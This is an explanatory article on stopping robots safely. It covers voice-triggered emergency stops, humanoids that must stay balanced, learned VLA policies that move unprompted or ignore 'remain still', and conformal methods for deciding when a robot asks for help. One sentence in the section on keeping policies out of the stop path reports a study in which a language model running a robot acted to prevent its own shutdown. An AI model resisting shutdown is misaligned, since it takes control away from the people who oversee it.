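ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for different parts of the body, based on when contact starts to hurt. For a hand, the limit is 140 newtons for a lasting squeeze (about the weight of 14 kilograms) and 280 newtons for a brief knock. In a simple model that treats the hand as a spring, the peak force is

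F = v × √(μk)

where v is the speed of the arm, k is the stiffness of the hand and μ combines the two moving masses (1/μ = 1/m_arm + 1/m_hand). Suppose the arm's moving mass is 10 kilograms and its speed is 1 metre per second. With the specification's values for a hand, 0.6 kilograms and 75,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 206 newtons. This is below the limit for a knock, because the light hand moves away with the arm.

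A hand against the fixture can't move away, so the full 10 kilograms counts and the peak force rises to about 866 newtons, three times the limit. The arm would have to slow to about 0.3 metres per second near the fixture, and then ease off so that the lasting force stays below 140 newtons. The calculation leaves out the push of the motors, which adds to the force.

Force limits also depend on what the robot is holding. A screwdriver in the gripper can pierce a hand at a force that a padded surface would spread harmlessly, so ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force.

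### Why a shouted "stop" isn't an emergency stop

Saying "stop" can be faster than pressing a red button, because a worker 3 metres from the button needs almost two seconds to walk to it. But nobody can rely on a speech or gesture recogniser to work every time, which is a better objection to using one than slowness. Machine noise can drown out a word, a gripper can hide a palm, and a frightened person may scream instead of saying "stop". The recogniser may also crash without anyone noticing. Engineers can test a button's contacts and wiring and estimate how often they will fail, but a learned recogniser's error rate changes with the accent, the lighting and the noise.

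An emergency stop must also work at all times, and a stop that passes through the software it is meant to override might not. Two recent designs that their developers call "emergency stops" show how far such software has come and what it still lacks.

### An arm that stops on one word

In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025) connected a small UR3e robot arm to speech recognition and a language model that plans its tasks. The planner receives an instruction only if it ends with the word "execute", so the arm doesn't react to every conversation. The word "stop" bypasses the planner and halts the arm until somebody says "okay".

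The bypass is the best part of the design because the planner takes about seven seconds for each step, and a stop command that had to wait for it would usually be useless. With the bypass, the average delay was 1.41 seconds, which is still long for a robot near people. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1.41 metres in that time. The UR3e's reach is only about half a metre, so it could finish many movements before the stop took effect.

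The researchers report that the recogniser detected "stop" every time, but only three people took part, and the results table appears to count the word once for each of them. A recogniser that missed half of all stop commands would still get three out of three right one time in eight. The researchers report no test with machine noise or with alarmed people.

The latch is a good idea because it keeps the arm from starting again when the shouting stops. But "okay" is a poor choice for releasing it, because it is one of the most common words in English. A worker with her hand in the fixture might say "okay, what happened?" and set the arm moving. An emergency stop requires a deliberate reset by hand and then a separate start, whereas here saying "okay" both releases the latch and restarts the arm.

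### A second model that listens

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *VITA-E*, address a different problem. A robot controlled by a large model often can't take in a new command until it has finished computing or carrying out the current action. VITA-E therefore runs two copies of the model:

1. The active copy controls the robot's movements.
2. The standby copy listens and watches for new requests.
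3. When someone says "stop", the standby copy produces a special halt marker.
4. The marker interrupts the active copy, ends its loop of new movements and sends a halt command to the robot.

To teach the model to recognize an interruption, the researchers took recordings of robots at work, inserted a command such as "Stop!" at random moments and added the halt marker as the correct answer. In a separate test of its responses, the model handled all of the stop commands correctly with this training and none without it.

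The system stopped a Fourier GR2 humanoid in all 30 trials. That is much better evidence than three spoken words, but it can't rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a factory. A system that missed one stop in ten would still pass all 30 trials about 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues also don't report how long the robot took to halt. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, though it could halt sooner because it doesn't have to finish a sentence first.

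The same system switched tasks correctly in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the model only replied to the new order, as if it were conversation, and the robot carried on with the old task. "Stop!" is easy to recognise as a command, but the model might also mistake "not there!" or "careful, my hand!" for conversation. The second copy wouldn't help, because both copies learned from the same examples and would probably misunderstand the same words.

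VITA-E's halt is also only a software command to stop moving. It doesn't by itself cut the power, so it resembles a category 2 stop, but with no safety controller to check that the robot stays still.

### What speech adds to a button

Speech and gestures are still worth having, as long as there is a certified stop device as a backup. IDEC, which makes emergency-stop switches, says hand-operated ones should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. A worker who has fallen may not reach that high, but she can shout, as can someone holding a heavy part in both hands or a bystander who doesn't know where the button is.

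Suppose a speech recogniser catches 95% of shouts in 1.4 seconds, and the nearest stop button is 3 metres away. In 1,000 emergencies, the recogniser would stop the robot about half a second earlier than the button in 950 cases. If there were no other way to stop the robot, it would keep running in the other 50.

But a voice stop could also delay people. If the worker shouts, waits 1.4 seconds to see whether the arm obeys and only then walks to the button, the arm stops after 3.3 seconds instead of 1.9. Training should therefore teach people to press the button if they can reach it, and otherwise to shout while they keep moving towards it.

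A sensible design lets the recogniser request a stop but never cancel one. Its output goes to the safety controller, which brakes the arm and checks that it stays still, so the stop doesn't depend on a VLA policy that might carry on or drop what the arm is holding. If the recogniser fails, the button, the distance sensors and the force limits still work. A false trigger, such as the word "stop" in an unrelated conversation, delays the factory by a few seconds.

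### A humanoid can't just switch off

All of this assumes that stopping a robot makes it safe. That is usually true of an arm bolted to a bench, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that a humanoid may fall over even with all its joints braked and its power off.

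The formula has no term for a robot that falls over after it has stopped. The humanoids in the group's survey average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If a rigid rod of that height topples over, its top end hits the ground at almost 7 metres per second. A falling robot can also hit anyone within about 1.6 metres. The arm in the worked example needed 1.20 metres to stop safely, so a humanoid that stopped at that distance and then lost its balance could still land on the worker.

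Agility Robotics, a US company, encountered this problem in early deployments of its humanoid robot, Digit. In *Built for the Real World*, the company says its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. They later moved the controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even so, Agility kept its robots behind barriers.

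A Category 1 stop doesn't fully solve the problem. A humanoid that is halfway through a step may have to take another one, or swing its arms, before it can stand still. Prather and Keller point out that these movements can create new dangers. The extra step could well be towards the person who said stop. If the fault is in the balancing software, the robot may not manage a controlled stop at all.

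### The patient and the hot pan

Losing power can be just as dangerous when a robot is holding something. Prather and Keller give the example of a humanoid helping an elderly person out of bed, a task that current standards for collaborative robots don't cover. The patient could fall if the robot's arms go limp, or be trapped if their brakes lock. If she said "stop" because the grip hurts, freezing in place is also the wrong response. The robot should stop lifting at once but keep supporting her, then ease its grip and lower her back onto the bed.

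A kitchen robot carrying a pan of hot oil may do harm by braking hard. If it slows from 1 metre per second to a stop in 0.3 seconds, the surface of the oil tilts by about 19 degrees. In a pan 24 centimetres across, the oil rises about 4 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking over a full second reduces the rise to about 1 centimetre, but the robot travels 50 centimetres before stopping instead of 15. Both ways of stopping are risky if a child is standing in front of the robot, so it would be better for it not to carry hot oil near children.

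A designer therefore has to decide in advance what a safe end state is for each task:

| What the robot is doing | What may happen if it cuts the power at once | Safer way to end |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moving a light part | Little, if the gripper holds on | Brake, then cut the power |
| Humanoid standing | It falls on somebody | Sit or kneel, then cut the power |
| Robot lifting a patient | It drops or traps her | Support her, lower her, then let go |
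| Robot carrying a hot pan | Oil spills on somebody | Slow down gently and put the pan on a flat surface |

A robot holding a pan may need to keep moving after someone tells it to stop, so that it can reach a safe state. The person may think it missed the signal and step in to grab the pan. The robot should say what it is doing and make only the movements it needs to reach the safe state.

A harder problem is that the right way to stop depends on what the robot is holding. The safety controller in a factory cell can have one fixed response because the arm always handles the same parts. A general-purpose humanoid might be carrying a towel or a pan of oil, and only its main software can tell which. A safe stop would then depend on fallible perception, which safety controllers are supposed to do without. Until someone solves this, it seems wiser to limit what such robots may carry near people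 than to rely on them to choose the right way to stop.

### The robot that kneels

Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, has a safe posture that doesn't depend on balance. The company unveiled it in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone close by, it moves away, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

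Kneeling makes mechanical sense, though it may look submissive. A kneeling robot doesn't have as far to fall and can stay put if it loses power. Kneeling also doesn't require the robot to work out what the person wants.

People can also stop Digit 5. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a hand-held pendant from FORT Robotics that stops a robot immediately. In a warehouse with hundreds of robots, the person holding the pendant has to know which ones it stops. ISO 13850 requires every emergency stop to show clearly which machines it covers, but a label that works on a fixed panel is less helpful when the robots are walking around.

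It is too early to know how well the kneeling works. The evidence so far comes mainly from Agility's own statements and video, and customers won't receive the robot until 2027. Useful figures would include how long it takes to kneel, how often it fails to notice a person and how often it kneels when no one is there. A person can come round a blind corner already closer than the safe distance, and the robot is still moving while it kneels. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story, notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

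False stops may also be a nuisance. If somebody passes every 30 seconds and the robot takes 10 seconds to kneel and get up each time, it loses a third of its working time. A manager might then be tempted to make the robot less cautious.

### A standard still in draft

Existing standards don't fully cover robots that balance. According to a proposal to ISO, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't apply in factories.

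ISO is trying to fill the gap with ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early version that experts comment on before the wider vote. A second part will cover how companies install these robots. A project to adopt the first part as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

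The standard won't cover the hardest cases even after ISO publishes it. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It excludes household and medical robots, and it doesn't address dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people at home, and the final draft of its revision was awaiting approval in June 2026. That revision considers physical contact between robots and people, but it also excludes medical uses, so neither document would cover a humanoid that lifts a hospital patient.

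## Do learned robot policies start and stop only when told?

A safety controller can halt a robot arm whatever its main software does, but it doesn't determine when the arm starts work. In many new robots, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy does that. In tests from late 2026, VLA policies usually started moving before anyone gave them a task, and moved even when told to hold still. Their training is probably a large part of the reason.

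### Training data without stillness

Engineers train most VLA policies by *imitation*. A person steers the robot through a task many times while software records the images, the instruction and the movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its predicted movements are close to the recorded ones. As Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, each recording begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, so the policy never gets an example in which the right response is to hold still.

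People do pause during recordings, but engineers often cut the pauses out. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open VLA policy, found that a policy trained on the pauses could freeze for good. Suppose an operator hesitates above a cup for two seconds while a camera takes 20 images a second. That gives 40 almost identical images paired with "don't move" and one paired with "move down". A policy that uses only the current image learns that the usual response here is not to move. Not moving leaves the image unchanged, so the policy keeps repeating that response and the arm stays still.

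Later projects have copied this step. *MoMaGen* (2025) removes stretches in which operators hesitated because they couldn't judge depth in a simulator, and *SCAP* (2026) removes any step in which the joints and the gripper barely move. This is sensible if the aim is to finish tasks. Keeping the pauses wouldn't teach a robot to obey "stop", because the instruction during each pause is still "pick up the cup". The data lack examples of a robot staying still because it was told to, or because it had no instruction.

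### The benchmark behind most of the evidence

*LIBERO* (2023) is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks designed for studying how robots keep learning new tasks, but researchers now commonly use it to test VLA policies. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 recordings per task, and a larger set of 90 tasks, according to *VLA-OS* (2025). In the LIBERO-Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen, with a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, some cream cheese, a cabinet and a stove, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

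The standard score is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its assigned task. An attempt scores zero whether the robot waits, tries and fails, or turns on the stove instead.

### Six models with nothing to do

Jang and colleagues measured behaviour that the standard score does not cover. They started each of six trained models, from five families, in the same 200 LIBERO-Goal states and changed only the instruction. They counted a robot as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position, touched nothing and completed no task.

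With an empty instruction, every model moved the arm in every episode. Five of the six often went on to complete one of the kitchen tasks:

| Model | Completed the task it was given | Completed some task, empty instruction | Completed some task, "do something" | Completed some task, "xxx" | Most common task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on the plate |
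| GR00T N1.7, trained further by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on the cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turning on the stove |

SmolVLA looks safer than it is because it rarely completed a task. With an empty instruction, it still moved its gripper to the stove and touched it in 198 of 200 episodes. The researchers' version of GR00T turned the stove on in 45 episodes, also without being asked. Users couldn't learn to expect one particular mistake either, because when the researchers reran the GR00T models with different random noise, the same starting state led to the same outcome only 47–65% of the time.

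For the two GR00T models at least, the instruction affected which task the robot did but not whether its arm moved. When given the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the models completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. When the instruction was impossible, such as "paint the cabinet red", both models still moved the arm every time, and they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes.

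The obvious safeguard, blocking the policy whenever there is no instruction, would have prevented everything in the empty-instruction column but nothing in the next two. This gap matters because speech recognisers produce garbled text. The one that Sangchai and colleagues connected to their arm handled 97.9% of ordinary commands correctly and got about one in fifty wrong. Policies like these would probably act on whatever text they received.

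### Three attempts to make a policy wait

Jang and colleagues first tried putting the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before every instruction. No model stayed still in any episode. Three completed more unwanted tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The models seem to have treated the sentence as part of the task description.

The researchers tried only one wording, but other evidence suggests that learned policies handle "do not" poorly. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that VLA policies learn mostly from positive commands, so a robot asked for any tool except the knife may hand over the knife. In their real-world tasks, π0.5 succeeded with such instructions only 12.4% of the time. Extra training raised this to 88.8%. However, that training teaches a robot which object to leave alone while it does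 something else, not to do nothing when it has to wait.

The next remedy was a *gate*, a check outside the policy. It runs the policy twice on the first camera image, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one, and measures the distance between the two predicted movements. If that distance is no greater than the policy's random variation would usually produce, the instruction has had no clear effect, and the gate holds the arm still. For the researchers' GR00T model, the threshold was 1.18. "Do something" typically gave a distance of 0.23, while a real instruction gave 2.67.

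This worked well for five of the six models. The gate held them still in at least 96% of the episodes without a real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of real instructions. But with π0.5, it let "xxx" through in 34.0% of episodes and blocked 22.0% of real instructions. The blocked instructions were mostly for three tasks, including the one that π0.5 usually does unprompted. The gate can't detect a request to put the bowl on the plate if the policy was going to put it there anyway.

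The gate also cannot detect whether a task is possible, and it works only at the start of a task. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of movements that their GR00T model predicted for different real instructions. On the first image, only 11.1% of the pairs were close enough for the gate to treat them as the same. By step 75, when the arm had usually touched something, 94.6% were, so a gate applied at that point would halt nearly every legitimate task.

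Finally, to supply the missing examples, the researchers retrained GR00T on ordinary recordings but replaced 15% of the instructions with blank text, an irrelevant sentence or random letters, and made staying still the correct response to those. They trained three models this way, changing only the random seed. In 1,800 episodes with inputs of this kind, the retrained models completed no tasks and almost never touched anything. They still followed real instructions about as well as before.

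But the arms tended to drift. Depending on the input, one model stayed within 5 centimetres in 87.5–100% of episodes, another in 25–81% and the third in 1–57%. A slow drift is much less dangerous than an arm that turns on the stove, though it would worry a worker with a finger beside the gripper. Because the results vary so widely, an engineer would have to test every retrained model, as the same training method may work once and fail the next time.

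All three models also moved every time the instruction named something that wasn't there, such as a refrigerator, and in 66–70% of those episodes they completed some other task. They had learned to recognize a non-task from the wording of the instruction, but not to check whether the object it named was in the kitchen.

### Forbidden tasks that are already under way

The figure for step 75 shows that once the arm was close to an object, the instruction had little influence on what it did next. A person who changed their mind that late could have done little to redirect the arm with a new instruction.

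Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind VITA-E, studied a related problem in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They used several methods to retrain OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, never to do a particular task. They then let the original policy begin that task and handed control to the retrained one, either soon after the gripper closed or about halfway between that point and the end of the task.

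One of the retrained policies had learned to refuse by returning the arm to its home position. It never turned on the stove when it had control from the start, but when it took over partway, it turned the stove on in 97.5% of early takeovers and 100% of later ones. It did stop putting the wine bottle on the rack, but in 65% of the later takeovers something fell, typically the bottle. A test that counted only finished tasks would have missed these falls and given the policy a perfect score on the bottle task.

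The table below compares the methods' average results across three LIBERO suites. SAFI is the researchers' own method, and the last column shows average success on other tasks from a normal start.

| Policy | Finished the forbidden task | Dropped or knocked down an object | Pushed commands to the controller's limit | Completed permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
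| Trained to get the forbidden task wrong | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained to return home | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

A low completion rate can be misleading. The policy in the second row failed at the forbidden task because it failed at everything, and it drove the arm as hard as the controller allowed. The original policy's drops are less alarming than they look, since most happened while it was successfully putting groceries in a basket.

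### Teaching a policy to keep hold of the bottle

SAFI (*State-Aware Fallback Imitation*) reuses the recordings of the forbidden task, but changes the correct response at every moment to keeping the arm still and leaving the gripper as it was. The gripper should therefore stay open if the robot hasn't yet grasped the bottle, and closed if it has.

The policy predicts eight actions at a time, and each action is seven numbers, six for the arm and one for the gripper. The error of a prediction is the average difference over all 56 numbers:

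error = (1/56) × Σ |predicted number − target number|

Training then minimises the sum of two average errors:

loss = error on the forbidden task, measured against holding still + error on permitted tasks, measured against the recorded movements

Suppose the arm is carrying the bottle and the policy predicts everything correctly except the sideways movement, which is 0.5 off target in all eight actions. The error is 8 × 0.5 / 56, or about 0.07. A gripper number that is off by 0.5 adds as much to the error as a sideways number that is off by 0.5, even if it makes the arm drop the bottle. The formula gives no extra weight to errors that affect safety, so the method depends on the policy learning its targets closely.

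Both parts of the loss are necessary. The policy finished the forbidden task in nearly every episode when trained without the holding examples, and it held still whatever it was asked to do when trained without the permitted tasks.

A policy trained on holding examples from only the beginning of a task apparently learns very little about stopping in the middle. When Liu and colleagues used only moments before the gripper closed, the policy did not do the task from a normal start but finished it after 98.7–100% of takeovers. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole recording, it finished the task after 0.6% of takeovers.

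SAFI's remaining failures were mostly on one task, moving a bowl that stood between a plate and a small dish. The robot still finished it after 27.5% of the later takeovers. When the researchers doubled the length of these episodes, the share that ended with the gripper still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the robot usually let go after holding on for a while.

The results are good, but the problem is narrow. All the tests ran in simulation, on one model with one training seed. The three seeds Jang and colleagues compared gave very different amounts of drift. Liu and colleagues also included only tasks where a simple hold command kept the robot from finishing the task and from causing an accident. They say an unstable object may need a controlled movement instead, as would the patient or the pan of hot oil in the earlier examples.

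Most importantly, the researchers in this experiment switch to a policy for which the task was always forbidden, instead of telling the robot to stop. That is useful for a home robot that should never touch the stove, but a worker who wants the arm to fit a part now and hold still a moment later needs a different method.

### Telling a policy to remain still

*DeRail* (2026) comes closest to a live stop test. It also used OpenVLA-OFT, and added 100 short training examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm didn't move. In each of 50 simulated runs, the policy received "remain still" partway through an ordinary kitchen task. The software discarded any movements left over from the old instruction so that they couldn't keep the policy from obeying.

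The policy failed to keep the gripper still in all 50 runs. The gripper travelled an average of 7.9 centimetres in the first second after the instruction and 41 centimetres in the first five seconds. Even in the best run, it ended up 10 centimetres from where it should have stayed.

A further experiment in *DeRail* suggests why. The researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" while the gripper was on its way to a bowl, and OpenVLA-OFT picked up the bowl in all 20 cases. When they blanked out everything except the robot and the bowl, it still did so in 17. When they hid the robot from one camera and froze the view from its wrist camera, it never picked up the bowl, although the arm kept moving. In nearly every recording, a gripper just above a bowl goes on to grasp it, and this pattern seems to affect the policy more than the instruction does.

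SAFI succeeded with the same base model, but on an easier problem. When a task is forbidden, the right response to its instruction is to hold still from beginning to end. After a live "stop", a few words must make the policy do the opposite of what it would have done a moment earlier in the same scene. *DeRail*'s examples of holding still also began from sampled arm positions with an open gripper, not from real tasks in progress. Better examples might well help, but a policy that failed 50 times out of 50 needs to improve a great deal.

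### On real robots

Real arms have similar trouble when someone changes the task, which is easier to test than stopping. *DeRail* tested an arm by telling it to pick up a red or a blue block and then switching to the other colour. The arm picked up the new block in 2 to 7 of 20 attempts, depending on the colour and the timing. In *Causeway* (2026), a real arm running π0.5 followed a new instruction in 42.9% of attempts when the instruction came midway through the approach, and in 14.3% when it came just before the grasp. In the other attempts, the arm tended to stall or keep moving towards the old object.

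Both papers offer remedies that help a lot. *Causeway* raised success to between 82% and 100%, and *DeRail*'s method raised it to between 10 and 15 out of 20. The latter also asks the policy what it would do under an old or competing instruction, and steers away from that:

corrected movement = new movement + w × (new movement − old movement)

where w sets the strength of the correction. This makes sense for switching from red to blue but not for stopping. If the new movement is correctly zero, the formula gives −w × old movement, and the arm backs away instead of holding still. A worker whose other hand is behind the arm wouldn't thank it.

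Interrupting a robot at the wrong moment can make it drop what it is holding. *CIRRA* (2026), a system for a humanoid that gets new requests while it works, therefore labels each part of a job as one it can interrupt immediately, at the next safe point or only at the end. Those labels suit a change of plan, but a robot that finished an "uninterruptible" step after somebody shouted "stop" would be failing to obey.

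The humanoid in VITA-E stopped every time it was told to, but its language model had been trained to trigger the stop, so the part of the system that generates movement never had to learn to stay still.

### Keep the policy out of the stop path

These results strengthen the case for sending a stop signal straight to the safety controller instead of through the learned policy. In the two simulation studies, ignoring the policy's commands was the most reliable way to keep an arm still. Liu and colleagues' simple hold command, which involves no learning, let held objects shift by an average of 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 for SAFI. An arm held by Jang and colleagues' gate moved a few millimetres at most.

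The same goes for a planner above the policy. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model running a robot acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

A stop should also disconnect the policy's output from the motors and discard any queued movements. Training a policy to hold still is worthwhile as a second safeguard, because it could limit the damage when a garbled command gets through.

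Starting needs a similar separation. The policy's movement commands should reach the motors only while a specific task is active. A separate component, such as a planner that can ask for help, also has to check that the task is possible in the scene.

A robot arm may ignore a new instruction when it restarts after a stop. Suppose the worker halts the arm just above a part and then tells it to fetch a screwdriver. Policies are most likely to ignore a new instruction when the gripper is in this position, so the arm may grab the part as soon as somebody releases the stop. VITA-E avoids this when it changes tasks by reversing its recent movements until it reaches its starting pose. That would help here, but the worker may have reached into the space behind the arm while it was stopped. The arm should retreat only after she tells it to move, and with its distance sensors still able to stop it.

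## When should a robot ask instead of acting?

A robot that can ask for help needs a rule for when to do so. If it asks about everything, the person might as well do the job herself, but if it never asks, it will sometimes cause damage that a short question would have prevented. This rule applies to instructions that start or direct an action. When the robot receives a stop signal, it should halt first and ask afterwards.

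### The cost of a guess and the cost of a question

A robot should ask when the expected harm of acting on its best guess is greater than the cost of the question:

(1 − p) × H > C

Here p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, H is the harm if it is wrong, and C is the burden of asking, including the delay and the interruption. The formula assumes that the answer removes the robot's uncertainty.

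Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the plastic bowl in the microwave. Two white bowls stand on the counter, one plastic and one enamelled steel, and the robot estimates a 52% chance that the left one is plastic. If asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and ruining the microwave carries a penalty of 100, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.48 × 100 = 48, so the robot should ask.

Now suppose she asks for a cup and there are two identical ones. The robot is again 52% sure which one she means, but getting the other would hardly bother her. If the penalty for a wrong guess is 0.1, guessing has an expected penalty of about 0.05, and the robot should hand her a cup without asking.

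The odds are the same in both cases, so a robot can't use its uncertainty alone to decide whether to ask. Given these consequences, it should be at least 99% sure before it puts a bowl in the microwave, and it never needs to ask about the cups.

People don't always know the answer, however. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this in the calculation. In their simulation, a robot arm fails at a task and has to work out why before it tries again. The right repair costs 1 and a wrong one costs 10 more. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If a question costs 3, a robot that is 40% sure of its diagnosis expects to pay 7.0 by acting and 5.4 by asking, so it should ask. At 80% the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point moves with the price of the question:

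| Price of a question | Ask if the diagnosis is less likely to be right than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

A robot may also be able to get the information it needs from its own sensors instead of a person. When an object slipped out of the gripper, the best classifier using camera images identified the cause about 55% of the time, while one using force readings from the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. A robot with force sensors should check them before it interrupts anybody.

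### From scores to a question

The rule needs a trustworthy value for p, and a language model's own scores often aren't trustworthy. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a way to use such scores anyway. Their method, KnowNo, relies on *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works like this:

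1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes several candidate actions. The software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. Its probability for each letter becomes that action's score. (Scoring whole sentences would penalise long ones, because each extra word lowers the probability.)
3. Before the robot goes into use, engineers run the model on a *calibration set*, a collection of scenarios in which a person has marked the right action. They note the score that the model gave the right action each time.
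4. They choose a cut-off low enough that the right action would usually have passed it.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks.

In the paper's main example, a person says "Place the bowl in the microwave, please" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The model gives these scores:

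| Candidate action | Score | Reaches the cut-off of 0.21? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

Two options survive, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

A small example shows why the cut-off works. Suppose engineers want the right action to survive 80% of the time and have only nine calibration scenarios. The model gave the right actions scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.45, 0.21 and 0.10. If a tenth scenario is of the same kind, its right action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, which means scoring at least 0.21. In general, with N scenarios and an accepted error rate of ε, the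 cut-off is the score in place

(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

counting from the highest. For nine scenarios and an error rate of 20%, that is the eighth.

Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios. Any one collection might be unusually easy, so they aimed a little higher than the rate they wanted. By a rough calculation, a designer has to aim for about 89% to be 99% sure that the robot will reach at least 85%.

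### What the guarantee covers

This argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. If they are poor, the cut-off falls, more options pass it and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still reached the target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

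The guarantee does require new scenarios to come from the same mix as the calibration set. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop, or in the same kitchen after somebody fills it with unfamiliar gadgets. Ren and colleagues name three further conditions:

- The text must describe everything relevant in the scene. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the robot won't ask about it.
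- The person must answer correctly. Someone who says "the metal one" without thinking can still ruin the microwave.
- The robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses.

The guarantee also applies only to the average across all instructions. If half of the instructions are clear and the robot gets all of those right, it can be right 85% of the time overall and still get 30% of the ambiguous ones wrong.

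In tests on real robots, the researchers compared KnowNo with "Simple Set", which keeps adding options, starting with the most likely, until their scores add up to a chosen total. They set that total so that Simple Set planned as well as KnowNo.

| Test | Method | Chose the right actions | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
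| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Arm sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Asking helped a lot in both tests, and KnowNo needed 14 percentage points less help than Simple Set to plan equally well. In the kitchen, however, the robot planned 87% of its tasks correctly but completed only 76%, because the guarantee doesn't cover grasping errors.

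The sorting test required several decisions in a row, so Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score that the right action received at any step. This makes the guarantee cover the whole job, but it also lowers the cut-off. Even with a target of only 75%, the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting jobs. For a job as small as putting away three toys, answering questions might take a person longer than doing it herself.

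Calibration also requires labelled examples, and labelling them took the researchers about an hour and a half for the one-step tests and four hours for the longer ones. They suggest that a home robot could collect its own examples by asking its owners what they meant, which would mean many questions at first and fewer later.

### When the number of options misleads

KnowNo counts how many options reach the cut-off but doesn't account for how much harm each could do. If two identical cups score 0.44 and 0.41, both reach it and the robot asks a pointless question. Failing to ask when it should is more dangerous. Suppose the model gives 0.80 to heating the left white bowl and 0.20 to heating the right one. Only the left bowl reaches the cut-off of 0.21, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. With the penalties used earlier, the expected harm is 0.20 × 100 = 20, or twenty times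 the penalty for asking a question.

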